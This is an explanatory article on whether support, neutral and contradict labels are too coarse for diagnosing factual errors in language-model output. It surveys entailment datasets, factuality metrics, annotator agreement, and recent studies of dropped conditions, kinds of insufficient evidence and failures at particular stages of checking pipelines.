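# Why support, neutral and contradict labels are too coarse for diagnosing factual errors in generated text

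## How generated text is checked with three labels

Language models write fluent text that is sometimes wrong. A common way to catch the errors is to compare the text with a source, such as the document a model had to summarise, a passage from a search engine, or a quotation the text relies on. A human or machine checker gives one of three labels to each claim, meaning any statement in the text that a reader could check against the source. The checker assumes the source is true and labels a claim *supported* if the source establishes it, *contradicted* if the source rules it out, and *neutral* if the source does neither.

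Each label records a verdict but not the reason for it. A claim with a wrong date and a claim with a wrong name are both labeled "contradicted", so whoever repairs them must work out again what is wrong with each. Some researchers therefore want finer labels. They and the defenders of coarse labels disagree about whether people and models can apply finer labels reliably at a reasonable cost, and whether such labels help anyone find and fix errors.

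### Textual entailment

The three labels predate today's language models. They come from textual entailment, also called natural language inference, a task in which a person or program reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the task to their annotators with a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field", and three sentences to compare with it.

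| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment (supported) | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | The dogs may be puppies and may be after a stick, but the caption settles neither point. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | The dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. |

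Entailment has a direction. A caption describing two dogs in a field entails that there are animals outdoors, but not the reverse. A checker of generated text treats the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

In formal semantics, one text entails another only if the second is true in every circumstance in which the first is true. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini chose a looser standard when they ran the first public contest in recognising entailment, for a European research network named PASCAL. In their account in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, using ordinary knowledge of language and the world. Very probable inferences counted even if they weren't certain. For example, one text mentions a shootout in May 1993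 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers conceded that he could in theory have been badly wounded that May and died in 1994, but they marked the pair as true because no ordinary reader would take the text that way. So from the start, "supported" has meant that a sensible reader would find the claim highly plausible given the text.

### From two labels to three

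The 2005 contest had only two labels, true and false. A hypothesis was labeled false if the text contradicted it or if a reader could not infer every part of it from the text. The third label was tried in 2007 and entered the main contest in 2008. *TAC 2008 Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) Track*, the event announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the label was added because systems should distinguish a hypothesis that the text leaves open from one that the text shows to be false.

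*The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, describes a set of 1,000 pairs, each made up of a text and a hypothesis. Half were entailments, 35% were "unknown" and 15% were contradictions. In one text, a tornado killed four people at a boy scout camp in Iowa. The hypothesis that it killed four boy scouts is unknown, since the dead may have been adults. Another text, about falling food prices, contradicts the hypothesis that food prices are increasing. Systems at the time had an average accuracy of about 51% with three labels, compared with 58% with two. People sometimes found three labels harder too. Three annotators judged every pair, and the organisers discarded the pairs on which they disagreed. Often one annotator had overlooked a detail that made the hypothesis more specific than the text. In other cases, they disagreed about whether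 the text contradicted the hypothesis or just didn't settle it.

These contests offered about a thousand pairs at a time, too few to train a neural network. Bowman and colleagues supplied 570,152 in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. They showed photo captions to some 2,500 online workers and asked for one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, which gave them equal numbers of each label. Tying both sentences to one photo also usually makes it clear whether they describe the same event. Without that, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences concern the same boat, but is neutral towards it if they do not. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI,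 which applies the same three labels to 433,000 pairs from ten genres of writing and speech, including telephone calls and travel guides. In both collections, five people labelled each pair in a sample, and all five agreed on about 58% of those pairs.

Fact-checking adopted the scheme with one large change. A fact-checker has to find the premise, which annotators for SNLI and MultiNLI are given. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, and had other annotators search Wikipedia for sentences that would settle each one. The labels were "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info", the last for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle. Annotators had to ask whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe the claim true or false. Thorne and colleagues advised them to leave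 out their own knowledge of the world. A sentence that introduces Shakira as a Colombian singer, for example, does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. The organisers of the 2005 contest had expected annotators to use their knowledge of the world. The same three labels can therefore have different thresholds in different datasets, and a model trained on one dataset will not necessarily match the labels in another.

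By 2021 the scheme was routine. In their survey *Automated Fact-Checking*, Zeng, Abumansour and Zubiaga (2021) describe the process as finding claims worth checking, retrieving evidence and then reaching a verdict. The verdict is commonly one of these three labels.

### Checking a generated answer

An invented source text reads: "The Eastmere Bridge opened in 1931. It carries two lanes of traffic." A model given this source answers a question with "The Eastmere Bridge opened in 1931, carries four lanes of traffic and cost more than the town had expected."

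First, a language model splits the answer into short statements that make sense on their own, here the opening date, the number of lanes and the cost. (Splitting brings problems of its own.) The second step pairs each claim with evidence. In this example the source is already provided, but for an open question the system has to search for one. Another language model, the judge, then reads each claim beside its evidence and labels it. Here it labels the opening date "supported", the claim of four lanes "contradicted" and the remark about cost "neutral". The final score is usually the share of claims labelled "supported", which here is one in three.

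*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes three widely used versions of this procedure, which differ mainly in the first two steps. FActScore, built for biographies, splits an answer into single pieces of information. SAFE adds a step that rewrites vague references, such as "it", and another that drops claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could verify, and checks each against ten web search results. In medicine, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) also applies the method, using GPT-5.1 to split research conclusions into single facts and model judges to compare them with reference conclusions. Choosing a suitable model for each step of the splitting cut its cost from 35 to 13 cents per conclusion.

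Factual precision is the share of claims that are supported, or *S*/*T* for *S* supported claims out of *T*. A claim that the evidence contradicts therefore lowers precision exactly as much as a claim that the evidence does not address. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) has a judge assign all three labels and, for this reason, reports contradictions as a separate rate. In its tests of six models, all since overtaken, "not supported" was the largest group for every model and every dataset. Other work uses only two labels. *FactCorrector* (2026) counts a claim as supported if at least one passage "undebatably supports" it, and as not supported otherwise. These are the two labels of 2005, with a stricter test for the first.

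All these scores measure how a claim relates to the evidence chosen to check it, so they change when different evidence is chosen. Amatya and colleagues compared five methods of training models to be more factual, and found that changing the evidence source or the judge shifted the results more than any of the five methods did. They also found that removing supported claims that were irrelevant to the question lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the methods that gave long answers.

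### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers call generated content a hallucination when the source does not support it, and they commonly divide hallucinations into two kinds that correspond to the labels. Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya give the usual mapping in *NLI to the Rescue*, where a contradiction is an intrinsic hallucination, a neutral claim is an extrinsic one and an entailed claim is not a hallucination. The claim that the Eastmere Bridge has four lanes is then an intrinsic hallucination, and the claim about its cost is an extrinsic one. Two surveys, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), define the terms in the same way.

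*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) sorted hallucinations by where their material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one brings in material from outside it. One of the paper's intrinsic examples is a summary that calls the politician Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", which the article does not confirm. Under the entailment labels, a claim that the source does not confirm may well be neutral, so equating "intrinsic" with "contradicted" is a later simplification, and the first term in one paper need not mean the second in another.

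An extrinsic hallucination can still be true. One summary that Maynez and colleagues examined dated the London election to 2016, which was correct although the article did not mention it. But more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations from the systems they tested were wrong.

Badathala and colleagues give each summary exactly one of their three labels, which is called multi-class labelling. This works badly when one text contains two kinds of error. The answer about the Eastmere Bridge, taken whole, contains both an intrinsic and an extrinsic hallucination, but a multi-class scheme can record only one of them. Multi-label labelling instead gives an item every label that applies. Maynez and colleagues avoided the problem differently, by having annotators mark each faulty stretch of words, or span, and label the spans separately.

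### Measuring agreement and accuracy

A label is useful only if different people would assign it to the same claims. The simplest measure of this is raw agreement, the share of claims that two annotators label the same way. Suppose two annotators sort the same 100 claims into supported and not supported.

| | B: supported | B: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: supported** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
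| **A: not supported** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 80 claims, so raw agreement is 0.8. But two people who each called half the claims supported by tossing a coin would agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for "supported" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for "not supported", or 0.5, and kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the annotators covered:

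kappa = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

Annotators in the 2005 contest agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

The correction for chance agreement depends heavily on how common each label is. If both annotators call 90 of the 100 claims supported and again agree on 80, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to about −0.11. The low score is justified because the two never agree that a claim lacks support. With three equally common labels, chance agreement would be a third, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.7.

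Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. For SNLI it was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, so annotators agreed least on neutral, even for descriptions of everyday scenes. For FEVER it was 0.68 across all three labels. Comparing studies requires care because there are several ways to estimate chance agreement. For *AVERITEC*, a collection of real-world claims with four possible verdicts, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) had a second group relabel 100 claims. Agreement on the same annotations was 0.619 by a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance, and 0.503 by Fleiss' version.

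To test a judge, researchers compare its labels with human ones. Accuracy, the share of labels that match, can be high even if the judge often misses a rare label. Suppose people mark 30 of 200 claims as contradicted, and a judge marks 20, of which 15 are among the 30. The judge wrongly marks 5 claims and misses 15, so its accuracy on this label is 180/200, or 90%. Its precision, the share of its "contradicted" verdicts that are right, is 15/20, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the contradicted claims that it found, is 15/30, or 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6, which is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average would be.

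The same formula, under the name F1@*K*, is also used to score a whole answer rather than the judge that labels its claims. Precision is then the share of claims that the evidence supports, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target number *K*, capped at 1. An answer with 10 supported claims out of 12, against a target of 20, has a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.5 and an F1@20 of 0.625.

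## What the three labels leave out

Agreement and F1 measure whether labels are correct. Critics argue that even correct labels omit what a person or program needs to repair a claim. An invented source sentence illustrates the problem: "In a trial of 412 adults with type 2 diabetes, the drug combined with a low-salt diet lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg over 12 weeks." Suppose a language model, given this sentence, writes six faulty claims.

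| Claim | Fault | Label | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug and the diet together lowered blood pressure by 16 mmHg. | Wrong figure | Contradicted | Change 16 to 6. |
| The drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg. | Dropped condition | Neutral | Put the diet back. |
| The drug and the diet together lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg and caused no serious side effects. | Invention added to a true statement | Neutral | Delete the second half or find a source for it. |
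| High blood pressure runs in families. | Unrelated to the source | Neutral | Delete the claim or check it against another source. |
| The drug and the diet together cure high blood pressure. | Inflated strength | Neutral | Replace "cure" with "lower". |
| The drug and the diet together lowered blood pressure by 16 mmHg and caused no serious side effects. | Wrong figure and an invention | Contradicted | Change the figure, and delete or source the second half. |

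Two of the neutral labels are open to dispute. The trial tested the drug only together with the diet, so the source doesn't show what the drug does alone. "Cure" greatly overstates a fall of 6 mmHg, but strictly speaking, the source does not rule out a cure. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a fact-checking dataset that draws on Wikipedia's tables as well as its text, asked annotators in such cases whether they would consider themselves misled by the claim, given the evidence. If so, they marked it as refuted. Thorne and colleagues treated "Shakira is Canadian" as not refuted, but under this test the same evidence refutes it. "Cure" would probably be marked as refuted too. But making the boundary stricter or looser only moves a fault from one label to another, where it is grouped with different faults.

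In the table, four different faults have the label "neutral", and a wrong figure shares the label "contradicted" with a wrong figure plus an invention, so a label alone does not identify the fault. Someone who had the list of six repairs but saw only the labels would, by guessing, match an average of two repairs to the right claims. A two-way scheme would label all six claims "not supported" and reduce that average to one. A more accurate judge would not help, because every label is already correct.

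An editor who can see the claim and a one-sentence source will notice the missing diet in seconds, even without a more specific label. Not knowing the kind of error matters more when nobody rereads the claims, for instance when a program has to choose the repair, or when a developer learns only that 12% of a model's claims are neutral and cannot tell whether the model drops conditions or invents findings. The labels also don't record how many errors a claim contains, or whether the fault lies in the claim or in some stage of the checking.

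### The kind of error

Neutral hides more kinds of error than contradiction does. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) argues that the label groups together logically dissimilar kinds of text pairs. Some involve an unrelated topic, like the remark that high blood pressure runs in families. In others, the hypothesis is more specific than the premise, as when a claim adds side effects to a result. In still others, the obstacle is pragmatic, meaning it comes from how people use language and not from what the words strictly mean. The paper also cites evidence that annotators across several datasets agree less on neutral than on the other two labels, which fits the low kappa for neutral in SNLI. It cites further evidence that models trained on neutral examples pick up accidental patterns more easily.

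The written definitions can be just as broad. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) defines labels for comparing a step of reasoning with the premise before it. Its "neutral" label covers steps that add information, steps that need intermediate reasoning, and steps that draw a broad conclusion from one possible case. The first kind needs a source, the second needs the missing reasoning written out, and the third needs a narrower conclusion. The "neutral" label still combines these problems even though the scheme has a fourth label, "implied", for steps that the premise makes plausible but doesn't establish.

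Dropped conditions deserve particular attention because the resulting claim looks so much like the source. Anuyah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CondRelBench*, give the example of a study in which two or more births lowered the risk of breast cancer only among carriers of a mutation in the BRCA1 gene. Without the last phrase, the finding becomes a claim about all women. They write each finding as (*E*₁, *R*, *E*₂ | *C*), where *R* is a relation between two things and *C* is the condition under which the source supports it. The blood pressure result would be (drug, lowers, blood pressure | with a low-salt diet). From each finding they made five test claims, which would look like this for the trial:

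| Edit | Test claim about the trial | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None | The drug lowered blood pressure in combination with a low-salt diet. | Supported |
| Condition removed | The drug lowered blood pressure. | Not enough evidence |
| Condition replaced | The drug lowered blood pressure in combination with exercise. | Not enough evidence |
| Condition contradicted | The drug lowered blood pressure in combination with a high-salt diet. | Not supported |
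| Relation contradicted | The drug raised blood pressure in combination with a low-salt diet. | Not supported |

The benchmark uses "not supported" to mean contradicted. It applies four different edits but has only two labels for the results, so a reader can't tell from the label alone whether to correct the condition or the relation.

The benchmark contains about 52,000 such claims, based on synthetic paragraphs, biomedical papers from the PubMed database and Reddit posts. On the PubMed claims, the language model Kimi-K2 correctly labeled 93% of those that kept the condition but only 15% of those that removed it. It labeled 36% of all claims with an altered condition "supported", which Anuyah and colleagues call the overgeneralization rate. Kimi-K2 scored 3% on their stricter measure, the scope preservation score, which is the share of findings for which a model labels all five test claims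 correctly. PubMedBERT, a small model that they trained on the same kind of material, scored 91%, so machines can do the task. Informal writing was harder, and the best score on Reddit posts was 65%.

These results show a second problem besides the lost information, since a judge that labels the shortened claim "supported" gives no warning. Anuyah and colleagues could trace the failure to missing conditions only because they had recorded which edit produced each claim. The three labels and an overall accuracy score would not have revealed this cause.

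### The number of errors

A claim with several parts can be right in one, wrong in another and unsupported in a third. Annotators who must give such a claim a single label need a rule, and the usual rule gives precedence to contradiction. *FEVEROUS* counts a claim as supported only if the evidence verifies every part of it, but as refuted if the evidence contradicts any part. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tell annotators to mark a claim as refuted if one part is refuted and the other lacks evidence.

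*VeriTrail* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations and tracing their origin, has annotators work through the possible labels in a fixed order. They first ask whether the articles support all parts of the claim, then whether they refute at least one part, then whether they conflict on some part without a clear resolution. Annotators record that support is missing only if none of these applies. In one example, the claim is that India overtook China as the most populous country in 2021. If the articles confirm the change of ranking but date it to 2022, the claim is labelled "At least one part is refuted". This is more precise than a plain "refuted", but the reader still has to find which part is wrong.

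The last claim about the trial combines a wrong figure with an invented finding about side effects. Under such a rule, the wrong figure decides the label, which hides the invented finding. An editor who sees "contradicted" compares the claim with the source, changes 16 to 6 and may well stop there, leaving the invented finding in place. If someone runs the check again, the claim is labelled neutral and needs a second repair. The first repair doesn't change the factual precision score, because the claim counts as unsupported before and after it. Giving precedence to neutral would hide the wrong figure instead.

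A single label loses more information as the claim gets longer. If a claim has *k* parts and each part can be supported, neutral or contradicted, there are 3^*k* possible combinations. Under the usual rule, one combination gives "supported", 2^*k* − 1 give "neutral" and the remaining 3^*k* − 2^*k* give "contradicted". For a claim with three parts, that is 1, 7 and 19 of the 27 combinations. A reader who sees "contradicted" knows that at least one part is wrong but knows nothing about the other two.

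Splitting claims into smaller statements removes much of this loss, but some claims have parts that are too interconnected to separate, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues needed their precedence rule for these. They also treat a claim about a whole period, such as "Alice has always been a strong supporter of industrial subsidies", as refuted if the evidence refutes it at any point in that period. The right repair may be to replace "always" with a range of dates, but the label doesn't indicate this. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of annotated Arabic answers, labels spans separately, as Maynez and colleagues did, so one answer can be marked for both a wrong name and a fabricated source.

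### Neutral verdicts that come from the evidence

A claim can also be labeled "neutral" because the search step failed. If the claim reports the trial's result correctly but the search returns the wrong passage, the judge should still answer "neutral", because that passage doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The claim needs no correction, and deleting it would make the text worse.

Evidence can be insufficient in many ways, and Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested whether a model that recognises one of them recognises the others. Their protocol, NEI-CAP (NEI stands for "not enough information"), records how the builders of a dataset produced each neutral example. It distinguishes these families:

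| Family | Evidence paired with the claim | What it might be for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | An empty field or a fixed "no evidence" marker | A blank page |
| Random irrelevant | A passage from an unrelated document | A paragraph about migrating birds |
| Position-biased | Sentences from a predictable place that do not settle the claim | The paper's opening sentence |
| Near-miss | A passage that shares many words with the claim | A trial of the same drug without the diet |
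| Cited non-rationale | A passage from a cited paper, but not the deciding one | How nurses measured blood pressure |
| Same-document | Other sentences from the document that settles the claim | How the researchers recruited participants |
| Fixed-claim | Insufficient evidence for a claim that also appears with deciding evidence | The trial's result in one test, its recruitment in another |
| Missing-hop | A chain of facts with one link removed | The result for "compound A", without the passage that identifies compound A |

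The main experiments used SciFact, a set of expert-written scientific claims that a model must check against paper abstracts. Qiu and colleagues trained the language model DeBERTa on one family of neutral examples at a time and tested it on the others. Each test set had 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 neutral claims, and only the evidence for the neutral claims changed. Two annotators inspected 250 near-miss and cited examples and found that the evidence was insufficient in 223. In the other 27, it supported or refuted the claim. Of the 223, 195 were hard, meaning that the evidence was related to the claim, and 54 of these were available for testing. The first three columns below give F1 for the neutral label, and the last gives the share of the 54 hard cases that the model labelled neutral.

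| Neutral examples in training | Own family | Near-miss | Cited | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 | 0.216 |
| Near-miss | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.561 | 0.691 |
| Cited non-rationale | 0.578 | 0.508 | 0.578 | 0.679 |
| Mixture of the three easy families | – | 0.379 | 0.273 | 0.178 |
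| Mixture of near-miss and cited | – | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.770 |
| Mixture of all five | – | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.915 |

The model trained on placeholders had learned to detect missing text, and it labelled none of the 54 hard cases neutral. It called 87% of them supported and the rest refuted, and gave "neutral" an average probability of about 1%. In all fifteen training runs, across three models, the score was 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on near-miss and cited evidence. Simpler versions of the experiment on FEVER and on HoVer, a dataset whose evidence is spread over several Wikipedia articles, gave the same two scores.

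Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that placeholder training is a deliberate extreme. Training on random passages is less artificial because the model reads real text. The model trained this way still recognised only 21.6% of the hard cases and called 57% of them supported, apparently because it had learned to detect a change of topic. There is no such change for it to detect when a claim about the drug is paired with a paragraph on how nurses measured blood pressure.

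Mixed training repairs much of this if the mixture includes hard examples. A mixture of easy families did no better on the hard cases than random passages alone, but training on all five families raised recognition of the hard cases to 91.5%. Even then, F1 was about 0.90 on each easy family and 0.80 on each hard one, so a single score for "neutral" would still hide a difference.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model that can follow written instructions, recognised 96.3% of the hard cases without any training on the task, partly because it overused their label, giving it to 45% of claims when only about 35% deserved it. After training on placeholders, it recognised 1.1%. Training on all five families brought recognition back to 85.6% and brought the model's use of the label close to the true share. The weakness is therefore not confined to small classifiers, although a model that has not been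 trained on poor examples may not have it. All the models were modest in size by current standards, and 54 cases are enough to reveal a collapse in recognition but not to rank the kinds of insufficiency.

In the same study, people had trouble telling kinds of insufficient evidence apart by eye, which counts against the critics. The two annotators agreed on the main verdict for 94.4% of the 250 examples, with a kappa of 0.73. When both had called the evidence insufficient, they agreed on the kind of insufficiency only 54.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.36. The finer distinction still clearly affects what a model learns. Qiu and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty of annotating it by recording the family when they build each example, instead of asking annotators to identify it afterwards.

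A study of human reasoning shows how often the choice of evidence can be at fault. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) examined 386 step-by-step solutions to logic puzzles, in which people cited the premises or earlier steps that each step rested on. A language model translated the steps into formal logic, and a program tested whether each step had to follow from what its author had cited. Of the 1,305 steps the program could test, 230 failed.

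Ansari and Liza then retested the 230 failures against all the premises of the puzzle, and 191 passed. In one puzzle, the first premise is that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and the second is that he sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The solution correctly concludes that some German politician sat in both, but it cites only the second premise, so the repair is to add a citation to the first and leave the sentence unchanged.

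The remaining 39 failures had three sources. In 21, the human reasoning was wrong. For example, one author was told that a song did not have all of a certain set of properties and concluded that it lacked a particular one. In 11, the language model had mistranslated a sound step, and in 7, the puzzle's formal version omitted or changed something in its wording, such as a premise that calls Bob a businessman. Only about 9% of the failures came from faulty reasoning, although "not entailed" was the correct output of the formal test in all 230 cases. Logic puzzles are tidier than generated text, so these proportions may not carry over, but a system that checks a model's claims only against the passages the model cites could also confuse faulty reasoning with other causes of failure.

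### The stage at fault

A checking system can go wrong at several points after it receives a claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) followed 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVERITEC through a system with separate stages. A search collects passages, a selection step passes up to eight of them to a judge, and the judge returns a verdict with its reasons. Validation rules then change the verdict to "not enough information" if the judge's reply does not support it.

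One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence that refutes it. The judge reasoned correctly that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported". Because no passage backed that verdict, a validation rule replaced it with "not enough information". A developer reading that final label would conclude that the search had failed and might pay for a better one.

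This was the usual pattern when the evidence was easy to find. In the first experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues gave the system small collections of the passages that human annotators had relied on. It wrongly returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted.

| What happened | Claims | Where to look for a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge did not receive all the evidence | 1 | Search or selection |
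| The judge had all the evidence and abstained | 15 | The judge and its standard of proof |
| The judge had all the evidence, and a rule overturned its verdict | 18 | The judge's replies or the rules |

Some of the abstentions occurred because the judge and the annotators applied different standards. The judge did not infer that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is not a horror film from a passage that calls it science fiction, whereas the annotators did. The rules also overturned some verdicts by mistake. One rule requires an extra check when a claim reports what somebody said, and "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because the program parsed "states" as a verb. On the AVERITEC claims, validation reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

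The mix of errors changed when the same system had to search full collections. For AVERITEC, the judge received all the web pages that the annotators had cited for only 6 of 99 claims, and accuracy fell from 65% to 36%. For Wikipedia, most of the added errors came instead from the 65 claims that the annotators had marked as "not enough information". The system had been right about 49 of these and was now right about 14. The small collections had contained nothing on the subject of most of these claims, but the full Wikipedia contains a good deal, and the judge mistook related passages for decisive ones, much as the models of Qiu and colleagues did with their hard cases.

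The exact counts come from one model with 9 billion parameters, and Pavlíček and colleagues had used all 293 claims while developing the system. The failures also occur in other models. When the researchers gave ten judge models from eight families identical evidence for the same claims, every judge gave a final verdict of "not enough information" for some of the 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The number ranged from 17 to 82 per judge. Eight of the ten judges also sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own assessment of the passages.

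More detailed claim labels would not recover this kind of information. The Labor Day claim might be labeled as reversing the meaning of its source, which is true and would help an editor. But a developer could not tell from that label that the judge had entered the wrong verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues discovered the mistake because they had saved the evidence the judge received, its full reply, and its verdict before and after validation.

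## The case for keeping two or three labels

Pavlíček and colleagues kept detailed records because they wanted to know why a checking system failed. Many users of such systems don't need to know the cause. A company that runs a chatbot may only need to know whether an answer contains an unsupported claim, so that it can hold the answer back. A developer comparing two models may only need to know which one produces unsupported claims more often. Defenders of coarse labels mostly claim that the labels do these two jobs, and rarely that they also diagnose the error, so part of their dispute with the critics is about which job matters.

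### Filtering and counting

A filter either accepts or rejects each claim. *Provenance* (2024) describes a checker for answers that a model writes from retrieved documents. The checker computes a factuality score for each answer and compares it with a threshold to accept or reject the answer.

Such a filter has to be cheap, because a short text can need many checks. The biographies in FActScore are only 110 to 150 words long, but each contains 26 to 41 short statements. Tang, Laban and Durrett calculate in *MiniCheck* (2024) that checking every statement against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. Their small checker, which answers only "supported" or "unsupported", judged about 13,000 claims for 24 cents, while GPT-4 cost $107. Its balanced accuracy was 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of supported and unsupported claims that a checker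 labels correctly, so a checker that calls everything supported scores 50% however rare the errors are. A later version takes about 200 milliseconds per check, according to its documentation, Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck*.

Sometimes nobody will ever repair the claim. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MADRec*, describe a system that recommends films, books and beauty products. A language model rates how well each item suits the user, states its confidence and makes a factual claim about the item. A small verifier then estimates the probability that the item's description supports the claim, and the system multiplies the three numbers:

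score = preference × confidence × support

Suppose a film has a preference of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8. With a support of 0.9, it scores 0.65. With a support of 0.1, it scores 0.07 and drops down the list, regardless of why the support is low.

In the same study, the verifier estimated the overall rate of unsupported claims well but was less reliable at identifying individual errors. The test set had 500 claims about films, of which human annotators found 400 supported and 100 unsupported. The verifier flagged 78 of the unsupported claims and, by mistake, 20 of the supported ones. Its estimate of the rate was therefore 98 in 500, or 19.6%, close to the true 20%, although 42 of its verdicts were wrong. That estimate is good enough for a developer who wants the rate, but an editor who checks only the flagged claims would spend time on 20 sound ones and miss 22 faulty ones. The estimate is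 accurate partly by luck, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel at this mix of claims. If only 5% of the claims were unsupported, a verifier with the same error rates would flag about 8.7%.

Tang and colleagues concede that their checker does not show which words of a claim are wrong. They argue that detection has to come first, because a model can explain errors reliably only if it can find them. That is a good reason to work on detection, but anyone building a filter also needs to know which errors it misses, such as the dropped conditions that Kimi-K2 usually mislabelled.

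### Pooling datasets

Human verdicts are expensive to collect, and each team writes its own guidelines. Tang and colleagues combined ten datasets into one benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. It pairs claims, mostly written by language models, with documents such as news articles, interviews and web pages. Five of the datasets already had two labels. In the other five, Tang and colleagues changed the top label to "supported" and all the others to "unsupported".

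| Dataset | Labels that became "unsupported" |
|---|---|
| WiCE | Partially supported, non-supported |
| REVEAL | Partially attributable, contradictory |
| Factcheck-GPT | Partially support, refute, irrelevant |
| ExpertQA | Partial, incomplete |
| LFQA | Partially supported, not supported |

A benchmark with three labels would have been much smaller, because only REVEAL and Factcheck-GPT label contradictions separately, and they supply about a quarter of the test claims. Tang and colleagues also say that contradictions are rare in the benchmark.

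Two labels also make training data easier to produce. One method in *MiniCheck* does this without having to establish what kind of error a claim contains. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish the fact only when combined. For the claim that the Eastmere Bridge opened in 1931, they might be "The bridge opened in the same year as the town hall" and "The town hall opened in 1931". GPT-4 turns all the sentences into a document that supports the claim, then writes a second document that leaves out one sentence and should no longer support the claim. A further check discarded the 53% of these second documents that still supported it.

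Earlier synthetic data imitated the known mistakes of older models by swapping names or negating sentences. Tang and colleagues point out that newer models make new kinds of mistakes, which a checker trained on the old kinds may miss. The label "unsupported" covers mistakes that nobody has catalogued yet. This is a strong argument against training on error categories, but a weaker one against reporting them, since a team can train a checker on two labels and still record the kind of each error it finds.

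Pooling also discards information from the original annotation. *Factcheck-Bench* (2024) presents the scheme behind the Factcheck-GPT labels, which was designed for correcting text as well as checking it. The pooled version gives a refuted claim and an irrelevant one the same label.

A pooled score can also hide which kind of reasoning a benchmark tests. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for 30,400 examples from LLM-AggreFact. They kept the 24,100 in which it reached the benchmark's verdict and read 1,000 of these to identify its strategies. Most of the reasoning consisted of finding a passage that matched the claim, but the mix differed greatly between datasets. In the news summaries from CNN, about half the examples required combining information from several places. Fewer than 1% required noticing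 that the document lacked something, compared with more than 70% in Factcheck-GPT. Checking a claim step by step accounted for at most about 0.9% of any dataset.

A checker can therefore score well on the benchmark and still fail at reasoning that the benchmark rarely tests. In one example, a document gives the boiling point of water as 212°F and the claim gives it as 100°C. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck rejected the claim. A smaller model, which Rao and Callison-Burch had trained to write out its reasoning, correctly accepted it, but its reasoning also included the false statement that 100°C equals 100°F. A developer who saw only the verdict would miss that error.

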